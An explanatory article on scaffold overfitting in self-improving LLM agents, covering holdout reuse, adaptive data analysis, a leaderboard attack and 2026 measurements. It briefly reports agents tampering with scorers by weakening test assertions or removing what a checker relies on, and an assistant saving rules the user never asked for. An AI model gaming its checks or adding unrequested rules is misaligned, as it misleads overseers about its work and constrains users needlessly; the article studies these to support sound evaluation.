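# Scaffold overfitting in self-improving LLM agents: how repeated testing turns a held-out set into development data, and how to audit for it

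## Scaffolds, self-improvement loops and held-out tests

Scaffold overfitting can occur when an AI agent improves by rewriting its scaffold, the software around its language model. The agent's instructions, tools and control code go through many small changes, and each change is tested on a set of tasks and kept if it raises the score. After enough rounds, the changes that were kept may suit those tasks but help little with others, even as the score keeps rising. Statisticians have long known that reusing test data causes this problem. It became pressing for agents once programs replaced engineers in writing and testing the changes.

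### The agent and its scaffold

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. To fix a bug or find a fact on a website, it needs a program that turns its text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a simple "scaffolding program" of this kind. The program sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of available actions, and the model writes its next action. The program then parses that text, runs the command on a virtual machine, adds the outcome to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck.

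The scaffold is everything in an agent except the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists its parts as prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and notes that it is now also commonly called a "harness". A developer can change the model or the scaffold without changing the other. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) held the model fixed and found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, ranged from 82% to 96% with different scaffolds.

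### One round of the loop

Mender, an invented example, is a small coding agent that fixes bugs in Python projects. Its model never changes. Its scaffold consists of a one-page prompt, three tools (a shell, a file editor and a test runner) and control code that stops each attempt after 30 turns. Mender's developers have 300 old bug reports, each with hidden tests that a correct fix must pass, and they randomly split the reports into three sets of 100.

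To begin a round of the self-improvement loop, Mender attempts the first hundred tasks and solves 52. Each attempt produces a transcript of every command and output, along with the final verdict. A proposer, usually an LLM and sometimes the same one that powers the agent, then reads the transcripts. It finds that in 11 of the 48 failures, Mender declared the bug fixed without running the project's own tests. So it writes an edit with ten lines of control code that reject "finished" until the test runner has run.

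The edited scaffold is now the candidate, and the scaffold in use is the incumbent. Both attempt the second hundred tasks. The incumbent solves 50 and the candidate solves 55. On 13 tasks, called discordant, one scaffold succeeds and the other fails. The candidate solves nine of these and the incumbent solves the other four. The developers' rule is to keep whichever scaffold scores higher, so the candidate becomes the incumbent and the next round starts from there. If it had scored lower, they would have rolled back the edit.

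Published loops follow this pattern with some variation. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the loop into four stages: diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the result. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a test bed from Scale Labs, limits the proposing agent to eight full evaluations. It saves every edit as a separate version so that the agent can return to an earlier one after a bad edit.

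### What a score estimates

Mender's developers have no interest in a hundred old bugs as such. They want to know how the agent will do on the bugs that users bring next month. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write this down as follows. Let *Q* be the population of tasks, *W* a task drawn from it at random, and *s*(*A*, *W*) the score of agent *A* on that task, between 0 and 1. The agent's true performance is the expected score,

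*V*(*A*) = E[*s*(*A*, *W*)], with *W* drawn from *Q*.

With pass/fail tasks, *V*(*A*) is the probability that the agent solves a randomly chosen task. We can't observe *V* directly, but we can estimate it with a benchmark score, which is a noisy estimate because it averages results over only the *n* tasks in the benchmark. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of five percentage points, so any score between 40% and 60% is unsurprising.

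Mender's gain of five points looks less solid in this light. If the edit made no difference at all, each discordant task would be as likely to favour the incumbent as the candidate, and the candidate would still win nine or more of the 13 about 13% of the time. The developers may have made a false promotion: they kept a change that does not raise *V*. (Sun and colleagues trace such errors to picking the best of several candidates, to testing again and again, and to the dependence of later candidates on earlier results.)

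This kind of noise is at least unbiased, since it raises any one scaffold's score as often as it lowers it. But this holds only if the tasks are a fresh sample that played no part in development, as Sun and colleagues state. A loop that repeatedly tests on the same tasks doesn't meet this condition.

### Three sets of tasks

Mender's first hundred tasks are its evolve set. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on restraining such loops, uses this term for the finite set of tasks whose feedback drives the search. The proposer may study the results on these tasks, often with full transcripts. The second hundred are the selection set, used to choose which candidate to keep. The third hundred are the sealed audit set. Their results influence no decision in the loop, and the developers score them only after they have a finished claim to test, such as that the final scaffold is better than the original.

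The label "held-out" is a poor guide to how a set was used, because many authors apply it to any set the proposer cannot read. The title of Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, applies it to a set used for selection. Shah and Kathrotia likewise describe a held-out validation split, although their acceptance gate uses it to decide whether an edit goes in. Hiding the transcripts offers some protection, but each keep-or-reject decision still carries a little information about the hidden tasks into the next round, so a set used for selection is development data whatever it is called.

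Some designs keep a test set out of the improvement loop entirely. In *MLExpert* (2026), a model optimised a scaffold for competition mathematics on all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, evaluating each candidate three times per problem. The researchers then froze the chosen scaffold and scored it on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 contests, which had provided no feedback during development or selection. Ursekar and colleagues choose the best version on validation tasks, score the test set only at the start and the end, and block the optimiser's access to it. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), agents that learn from playing games can see training transcripts and feedback when they reflect on their experience, but not held-out transcripts or scores.

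An audit set can also become development data after the audit, for example if Mender's developers dislike the result and adjust the prompt in response. The essay *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes a recording used to tune a recogniser's thresholds. Developers can no longer use that recording to confirm the recogniser or any descendant that inherits the thresholds, even if they start a new branch in the code repository or delete the result. They can still use it for an unrelated question, provided the new work inherits no choices from the old.

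### Overfitting and erosion

Suppose the loop runs for 40 more rounds, and Mender's score on the selection set rises from 50 to 68. The developers then run the original and final scaffolds on the audit set and get 50 and 57. Some edits, like the rule about running tests, helped on both sets. The loop kept others because they made a few selection tasks pass. For example, a longer time limit let one slow build finish, and a line in the prompt about date formats mattered in two projects.

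This is scaffold overfitting, a gain on the tasks used in the search that does not carry over to new tasks from the same population. The optimism gap measures it as the improvement on the reused tasks minus the improvement on fresh ones, which here is 18 − 7 = 11 points. With only 100 tasks in each set, chance alone could account for several of those points.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of agent benchmarks, points out that developers can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent and that, in the extreme case, a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many benchmarks. It gives the real example of STeP, then the leading agent on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena with a score of 35.8%. STeP contained hard-coded routines for the benchmark's tasks, including one that reached a user's profile by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. This design made sense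 for its developers, who wanted reusable routines for tasks known beforehand, but the score was a poor predictor of how well the agent would work on other websites.

Holdout erosion is the gradual loss of a held-out set's value as independent evidence when its results influence later candidates. It is caused by adaptive dependence, which means that a candidate has been shaped partly by earlier results on the same tasks that now test it. Erosion is a property of the test and can occur even when the scaffold has not overfitted. Even if all of Mender's edits were sound, its score of 68 on the selection set could not have shown this.

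Statisticians study "holdout erosion", which is not yet a standard term, as part of adaptive data analysis. In a founding text, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain that a holdout gives a valid estimate of a predictor's accuracy because the predictor is independent of it. In practice, analysts usually use a holdout more than once. They tune settings on it, use it to decide when to stop, or enter competitions in which everyone queries the same test set. Correcting for the number of tests is enough only if all the hypotheses are fixed beforehand, whereas a self-improvement loop chooses a new hypothesis in every round based on earlier results. The danger is clearest when one small set is used for both proposing and validating. In one such experiment in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026),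 the gain on 20 reused examples reached 24.44 points while the test results diverged.

### Contamination, tampering and forgetting

Three other problems can also make an agent's score misleading or make it collapse, and they call for different remedies.

Contamination means that the test answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact wording from the problem statement. Given a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, so it helps both the scaffold a loop starts from and the one it ends with. Contamination therefore tends to inflate scores more than it inflates the difference between two scaffolds, though an edit that prompts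 better recall could increase the difference too. An audit set can be free of scaffold overfitting but not contamination, or the reverse. The solver model in *MLExpert* dates from April 2025, so its training data could include the 2023 and 2024 contests, but not the 2026 one.

Tampering raises the score by interfering with the scorer. Unlike an overfitted scaffold, which does solve the tasks it fits, an agent that tampers need not solve any. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. In one case, the score rose because the agent had removed something the checker relied on. Shah and Kathrotia list evaluator tampering as a failure mode separate from overfitting, with examples such as weakened test assertions and edited scoring scripts. They propose keeping the scorer and the logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. Fresh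 tasks alone would not help, because the agent could still alter the scorer.

Forgetting is the loss of an old skill while the scaffold adapts to a different kind of task. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a scaffold scored 94.0% on 50 bug-fixing tasks. After five more rounds of evolution on FeatureBench, a benchmark for adding software features, it scored 32.0% on the same tasks. The most common cause of forgetting across their experiments was a check written for one kind of work that obstructed another, such as a gate that accepts only new test files when the task calls for a change to the source code. The 94.0% may include some overfitting, because the loop had evolved on those same 50 tasks. But the unedited scaffold had scored 82.0% on them, so losing an inflated gain would not explain a fall to 32.0%.

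### From hand iteration to automatic loops

Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than language models, and judging the rewrites was difficult early on. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a system of the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard the bad ones. In theory, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 needed no such judgement because it would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement, but practical agents cannot produce such proofs.

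At first, people revised the scaffolds of LLM agents themselves. In a 2023 report, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help. In an appendix headed "Possible Task-Specific Scaffold Overfitting", they acknowledge that they had developed their scaffolds on tasks that partly overlapped with the ones they reported, so the results might overstate what the agents could do. They thought a large effect unlikely because they had tried to avoid changes that looked specific to a task, and because the agents seemed, informally, to do about as well on new tasks as on the old ones. Their sample edits support the first reason. For example, when GPT-4 tried to use the summarising command on a web address, they added a line to its instructions saying that the command did not work on addresses.

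The researchers acknowledged that the web-browsing tool was an exception. They had improved it using four tasks, one of which, listing the BBC's most-read articles, was also among the 12 in the evaluation. In the appendix, they recommend developing the scaffold on different tasks from those in the final evaluation. The possible bias mattered little for the report's main question because the agents failed most of the tasks anyway.

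Two years later Zhang and colleagues had automated the cycle. Their agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature, wrote it into its own code and received a score, and it repeated this 80 times. They named it after Schmidhuber's machine but replaced the proof with a benchmark score, so the evidence for each change was only as good as the benchmark. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks of the Polyglot coding benchmark that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the gain was therefore real, but it shrank from 24 points to 16.5. It was probably smaller still on tasks the search had never used, because the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks that guided it.

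In 2023, METR's researchers relied on two safeguards, their reluctance to write task-specific fixes and their impression that new tasks went about as well as old ones. Automatic loops have neither, so their developers have to build in substitutes, as Ursekar and colleagues did by preventing the optimizer from accessing the test set.

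## How repeated queries turn a held-out set into development data

Suppose that none of the edits Mender's proposer writes changes the scaffold's true success rate. The scaffold can still appear to improve because of the three sources of error that Sun and colleagues name: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and adaptive dependence. The first two would cause false promotions even if the developers had new tasks for every round. Adaptive dependence comes only from reusing tasks, and the standard statistical corrections don't account for it.

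### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose Mender's true success rate is 60%. Its score on 100 tasks then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The proposer writes 20 candidates, all with this same true rate. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 9 points, above the true rate. With 200 candidates, the highest score is on average about 13 points above it. Ten times as many candidates add only about four points because the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

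All the candidates attempt the same 100 tasks, so their scores share part of the error. If the set contains many easy bugs, for example, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. Picking the highest score inflates the result only through the part of the error that differs between candidates. That part grows with the number of discordant tasks, which one candidate passes and the other fails. Mender's incumbent and candidate disagreed on 13 of the 100 tasks. If every pair among the 20 candidates disagreed that often, the winner would look about 5 points too good, compared with 9 if the errors were independent. For the best of 200, the figures would be about 7 and 13 points. The effect would disappear only if all the candidates passed and failed exactly the same tasks, which rarely happens with LLM agents because even two runs of the same scaffold can give different results.

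Scoring the candidates and the incumbent on the same tasks makes false gains smaller but hardly any rarer. When 20 candidates and an incumbent are all equally good, each of the 21 is equally likely to score highest. A rule that selects the highest scorer will therefore replace the incumbent more than nine times in ten, even if ties go to the incumbent.

### Testing over many rounds

If each round tests one candidate with a significance test that wrongly accepts a worthless edit 5% of the time, 40 rounds of worthless edits produce two false promotions on average. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false promotion is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for self-evolving agents with this kind of guarantee, which covers each candidate but not the whole run. Many loops use no test and keep any edit that raises the score, so they accept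 a worthless edit about half the time on fresh tasks.

The textbook remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. For 40 tests and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each test is 0.125%. If each of the 40 rounds has 20 candidates, there are 800 tests, and the limit for each is about 0.006%. The correction works even if the tests are strongly correlated, because the chance that at least one gives a wrong result cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

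Both problems would remain even with fresh tasks in every round. The best of 20 candidates would still look better than it is in its own round, and 40 tests would still produce the occasional error. But the next round would measure the new incumbent on new tasks, so its lucky score would not carry over. On a fixed set, the incumbent keeps its inflated score and the next candidate has to beat it, so ten rounds of 20 equally good candidates amount to picking the best of 200. Fresh tasks would also stop the proposer from exploiting quirks of the old ones.

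Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that if each new analysis gets its own part of a dataset, the amount of data for each is divided by the number of analyses. Mender's developers have 300 bug reports, so 40 rounds would leave seven for each, too few to detect any but a very large improvement.

### Why ordinary corrections miss adaptive dependence

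A Bonferroni correction adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests, so each of those probabilities must be correct. They are correct if the candidate was fixed before anyone drew the tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, gives the standard argument. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one fixed classifier's score on *n* examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* fixed classifiers, the probability that any score is off by that much is at most *k* times this bound. The worst error among *k* scores therefore grows only in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*).

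In an adaptive search, the classifier in round *t* depends on all the earlier classifiers and their scores. Those scores were computed from the test examples, so the classifier also depends on the examples, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Multiplying by *k* doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for the number of tests, and each test is already invalid.

More elaborate procedures for tests that arrive one at a time have the same weakness. Dwork and colleagues explain that these procedures need every test to keep its statistical properties whatever the earlier outcomes were, which is not guaranteed when the analyst adapts freely to those outcomes. They also describe an older view of the problem, in which the analyst's mistake is to ignore the tests they would have run if the data had come out differently. If another edit had won in round 3, for example, Mender's proposer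 would have written different candidates in round 4 and every later round, and a valid correction has to count those candidates too.

A Bonferroni rule can still work in practice. Sun and colleagues included one in a live test where an LLM spent 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies land cover. The rule made no false promotions in 60 runs, although its guarantee did not cover this test. Adaptive dependence does serious damage only if the search makes good use of earlier results, and the clearest demonstration of how much damage is possible comes from an attack designed to cause it.

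### The leaderboard attack

In the Kaggle competitions that Blum and Hardt studied, contestants can repeatedly submit predicted labels and see a score computed from the hidden true labels. The attack requires no knowledge of the subject or even a look at the data.

Suppose 1,000 hidden labels are each decided by a coin flip, so no method can truly predict them with better than 50% accuracy. An attacker submits 100 random lists of zeros and ones, and their scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points. The attacker then swaps the zeros and ones in every list that scored below 50%, so a score of 49% becomes 51%. All 100 lists now score at least 50%, with an average of 51.3%. For each of the 1,000 positions, the attacker takes a majority vote among the 100 lists and submits the result.

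The final list scores about 60%. Each of the 100 lists is only slightly better than chance on the hidden labels, but their mistakes are largely independent, so the vote is more accurate than the individual lists. On fresh coin flips, the final list is right half the time. This variant follows the reference code in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them, which loses half the information and lowers the score to about 57%.

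A Bonferroni correction would not catch the trick. With 101 submissions and an overall error limit of 5%, any score above about 55.2% would count as better than chance, and the final list passes easily. A list chosen without seeing the other scores would have about a one in ten billion chance of reaching 60%, but the attacker used those scores to choose this one.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard score. That score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places made no difference, because the attack tolerates an error in each score of up to about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

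The attacker's advantage grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of labels, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. With 400 random lists and 1,000 labels, the vote reaches about 69%. Picking the best random list instead would reach 54% with 100 lists and just under 55% with 400, in line with the much slower growth of √(log *k* / *n*). The two methods differ only in the final vote, which uses earlier scores, while the random lists are all independent of one another.

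This can happen without a deliberate attack. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst has *n* samples of *d* attributes, all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then combines all the attributes into one model using those signs. The model's true value is zero, but on the same data it appears to be √(2*d*/(π*n*)). With 100 attributes and 1,000 samples this is 0.25, ten times the apparent value of a typical single attribute. A developer follows much the same procedure when they try 100 small tweaks to a scaffold and merge the ones that seemed to help. So does a loop that builds each candidate on top of the incumbent, since the candidate can keep the passes that every earlier edit gained by chance.

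### Why agents are not the worst case

An attacker guessing coin-flip labels has two advantages over a scaffold search. Each label has only two possible values, so a wrong guess reveals the right one, whereas a failed bug fix reveals little about what a working one would look like. The attacker can also change one guess without affecting the others. An edit to a scaffold usually changes the agent's behaviour on many tasks at once, and the agent still has to solve each task to score on it.

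*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with *m* equally likely answers per example, an attacker needs at least on the order of *m* times as many queries to reach the same bias. Feldman and colleagues also built the strongest practical attacks they could on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Their best attack started from a model with about 75% accuracy and used its two most likely answers for each image, which reduced the problem almost to choosing between two equally likely answers. After 5,000 queries, accuracy had risen by about 3 percentage points. On 50,000 examples that each had exactly two equally likely answers, the same number of queries would gain about 10 points. Feldman and colleagues thought it unlikely that a well-meaning researcher would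 carry out such an attack by accident.

Competition data mostly suggest that reusing a test set causes little overfitting, although in 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's competitions as clear evidence of the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later examined over a hundred of those competitions and found little evidence of a substantial effect. Blum and Hardt had already seen little overfitting in the one real contest they examined, which had 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest that many analysts use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry is clearly better than their previous best, which reveals far less about the test set than a deliberate attack on the leaderboard does.

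Two features of agent loops, however, increase the risk of overfitting. First, agent benchmarks are small, and even fewer of their tasks can affect a comparison between versions. Feldman and colleagues advise treating *n* in such formulas as the number of examples whose answer remains uncertain. If every version of Mender solves 40 of its 100 selection tasks and none solves another 30, only the remaining 30 can affect which version scores highest. Second, agent loops can provide far more detailed feedback than a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt's attacker sees only total scores and needs many of them. If the leaderboard also marked each label right or wrong, the attacker could learn all 1,000 labels from a single submission.

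### Limits on any scoring method

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that there is a limit to how far a benchmark's organiser can stop such attacks by changing how they answer, for instance by adding noise to the scores. In their setting, an analyst asks what fraction of a population has some property, and the organiser must answer from a sample of *n* cases. If the analyst fixes all the questions beforehand, the organiser can accurately answer almost exponentially many by reporting the sample averages. If each question may depend on earlier answers, no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about *n*³ questions against every possible analyst. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

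In the proof, a hostile analyst uses the organiser's own answers to work out which cases are in the sample. Identifying one case takes about *n*² questions. After identifying nearly all of them, the analyst can easily ask a question for which the sample gives a misleading answer. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of *n*² questions in total. This limit is essentially the best possible, because Dwork and colleagues had already described an efficient method that handles nearly that many questions by adding noise.

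For 100 tasks, *n*² is 10,000, which is more queries than most loops make. Staying below that number doesn't make a loop safe, because the theorems omit constant factors and describe the best scoring methods available. Plain scores become unreliable after far fewer queries, as the leaderboard attack shows. The limit also applies only when an organiser must answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt avoid it with their Ladder, a leaderboard that has to be accurate only about the best submission so far.

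### Counting what the search could have learned

An evaluator who knows exactly what feedback a loop received can calculate how far off its final score might be. The idea comes from Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper on holdout reuse, which showed that an analysis generalises if a short description captures everything the analyst learned from the holdout. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to LLM agents that do machine-learning research.

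The argument takes up the point about tests that might have been run. Fix everything about the loop except the selection tasks, including the proposer's random choices. The final scaffold then depends only on the feedback that came back from those tasks. If there are *M* possible sequences of feedback, the loop can end in at most *M* different scaffolds, and someone could in principle list them all before drawing a single task. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each scaffold on that list, and adding up the error chances for all *M* of them covers whichever one the loop produces. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the final score therefore lies within

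√( ln(2*M*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

of the true success rate, where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* the permitted error probability. This is still a correction for multiple comparisons, but it counts possible histories instead of the tests that took place.

After 50 yes-or-no answers, *M* is 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion. With *d* = 0.05, the final score is within about 6 points of its true value for a set of 5,000 tasks, but only within about 46 points for a set of 89. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of feedback.

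| Feedback from the selection set | Margin with 5,000 tasks | Margin with 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (scaffold fixed beforehand) | 2 points | 14 points |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 6 points | 46 points |
| 50 exact total scores | 21 points | over 100 points |
| One list of pass/fail results for every task | 59 points | 61 points |

Enlarging the held-out set does a lot to reduce overfitting when each test returns a short answer, but it hardly helps when each test returns a list of per-task results, because that list grows with the set.

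The margin shrinks if most answers are "no", since there are fewer ways to arrange a few successes among many failures. Bertran and colleagues allow at most seven improvements in 50 queries. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can be arranged in about 14 million ways, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. With 5,000 tasks, this gives a margin of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement. Sun and colleagues use a similar count of histories in REUSE, their rule for deciding which changes to keep.

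A margin of 46 points is vacuous, meaning that it rules out almost nothing of interest. The formula gives an upper bound on overfitting for every possible search, including adversarial ones like the leaderboard attack, so the margin does not show that the scaffold has overfitted by 46 points, or by any amount. An ordinary search may overfit far less than the bound allows. For example, a loop could receive a thousand exact scores and use them only to choose the instruction to run the tests before finishing.

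To test this possibility, Bertran and colleagues let agents based on Claude develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, with numerical feedback from a validation set. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent then received the prompt and the training data, but neither the original code nor any validation results. With 32 tokens, the fresh agents largely matched the original performance, so a line or two was enough to convey what mattered in the strategies, even though the original agents had seen a lot of feedback.

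The result was different when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used, and these extra gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt. So the amount of feedback alone does not determine how much a search overfits. However, most of these validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents were training models, so the experiments do not show how often a scaffold search on 100 tasks behaves as well.

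### How results reach the search

The calculation is valid only if *M* covers everything that the search learned from the tasks. An unrecorded look at the results can matter more than 50 recorded answers. For an evaluator who wants to reconstruct what a loop knew, these are the routes to check, starting with the most informative:

- Transcripts of the agent's attempts contain the task itself, the error messages and sometimes the solution. A proposer can copy any of this into a prompt or a tool.
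- Per-task results show which tasks are still unsolved, so the proposer can aim edits at them one by one. Even without the transcripts, a proposer that knows the task names can often guess what a fix requires.
- Total scores are all that the leaderboard attack needs. An exact score on 100 tasks can take 101 values, so it can convey nearly seven times as much as a yes-or-no answer.
- The keep-or-reject decision reaches the search even if the developers hide every score. Choosing among 20 candidates and the incumbent has 21 possible outcomes, not two. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier safeguards for restricting the feedback without counting these decisions.
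- Saved notes carry results forward after the original feedback has gone. The memory file of an agent may contain a lesson from round 3 that still shapes the candidates in round 30, or in a separate project that copies the file. The lesson may also be wrong. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, a study of personal assistants, illustrate this with a user who complains about a missing signature. The assistant responds by saving a rule that it must sign with the full name, and another about politeness, neither of which the user had asked for.
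- People watching a test curve can pass on information that the software withholds. If Mender's developers plot the audit score after every round and stop the run at its peak, they have used the audit set to pick a scaffold. The same is true if they restart a run that looks disappointing, or publish the best of five. The logs of the loop will show none of this.
- Earlier published runs on the same benchmark may have shaped the starting scaffold, the proposer's training data or the developers' idea of what works. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove requires an evaluation set that is independent of the initial system and of all the development data, and a popular public benchmark rarely meets that condition. Nor does a new run bring the number of queries back to zero. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the equivalent problem in competitions, where a contestant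 who opens a new account for every submission can defeat even the Ladder.

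## How much overfitting has been measured

Measuring scaffold overfitting requires comparing the gain on the tasks that guided the search with the gain on fresh tasks. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026, with conflicting results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that evolution tends to memorise the training tasks and that gains shrink markedly, or even vanish, on new ones. Sun and colleagues cite other work in which reusing a benchmark caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. The experiments behind these two summaries differ in test-set size, in what the search could see and in what it could change.

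### No average gain on 34 fresh tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies for evolving scaffolds on the same benchmark tasks used for the final scores. They ran their own test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, such as building a compiler or recovering a damaged database. They split the tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing.

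The starting scaffold gave the model one tool, for running shell commands. The search method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which one agent summarises each round's transcripts and another uses the summary to rewrite the prompts, tools and control code. AHE normally has another agent that looks in outside sources for scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. The researchers switched that agent off so that any gain would come from the search itself. After five rounds, they took the scaffold with the best validation result and ran it on the test tasks.

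The success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average over the three models was 63.2% before and after. The researchers tried ten rounds instead of five only with Claude Opus 4.6, and the success rate was 63.0%.

Each of these scores averages two runs on 34 tasks, or 68 attempts, so the changes for single models amount to about one attempt each. A test this small cannot rule out a modest real gain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran GPT-5.4 agents eight times each on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The success rate over all 89 tasks typically had a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. On 34 tasks, the same noise comes to about 5 points per run. Averaging over two runs and three models leaves a standard error of about 3 points in the difference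 between the two scaffolds, so the flat average is compatible with a true gain of up to about 6 points. Chance in which 34 tasks were put in the test set widens the range further. The choice of scaffold was also noisy, because each of the ten validation tasks was worth 10 points of the score.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but a simpler reading is that the search hardly improved the scaffold on any tasks. A scaffold can only overfit if it gains on the tasks used in the search, and here that gain was small. When they evolved and scored scaffolds on all 89 tasks, with the benchmark's unit tests as feedback, the average success rate of a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. There was no gain on fresh tasks, so the optimism gap is about two percentage points. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate searches.

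### What the same budget buys without evolution

A loop attempts each task many times, and an agent with more attempts will solve more tasks, whatever its scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore gave several methods the same number of attempts, five per task. In parallel sampling, the unchanged scaffold makes five independent attempts and the best one counts. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one.

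With the unit tests guiding selection, parallel sampling reached 82.0% on average, against 69.7% for the evolved scaffold. These figures are not directly comparable, because the unit tests also decide whether a task counts as solved. Parallel sampling therefore gets credit if any of its five attempts passes, while 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to 82.0% against 79.0%, and sequential refinement beats both at 87.1%. Evolution still comes last, so there is no sign that rewriting the scaffold let the model solve tasks it could not already solve.

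Most users' tasks come without unit tests. When the model had to judge its own attempts instead, parallel sampling raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while evolution lowered it to 67.4%. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop under evolution, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Revising a scaffold based on the agent's assessment of its own work can evidently lower its scores.

Developers need to evolve a better scaffold only once, whereas parallel sampling takes five attempts on every future task. A lasting gain of a few points could therefore justify the search, even if sampling scored higher when the two were compared. But the developers would first have to show that the gain exists, and they can't do that with a score that mixes the effects of better scaffolding and extra attempts.

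### Long games

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report a clear success in a revised version of the paper. They suspected that a scaffold could add little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. So they had the agent play long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback, and let it revise its scaffold for the game it was playing.

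ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of visual puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needs. On the 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 with one it could rewrite. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1 and 38.2. Much of the benefit came from small programs that the agents wrote to inspect the screen. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra could not reliably compare the symbols it saw. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes, and all six in 256 when it could also write tools. On five simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

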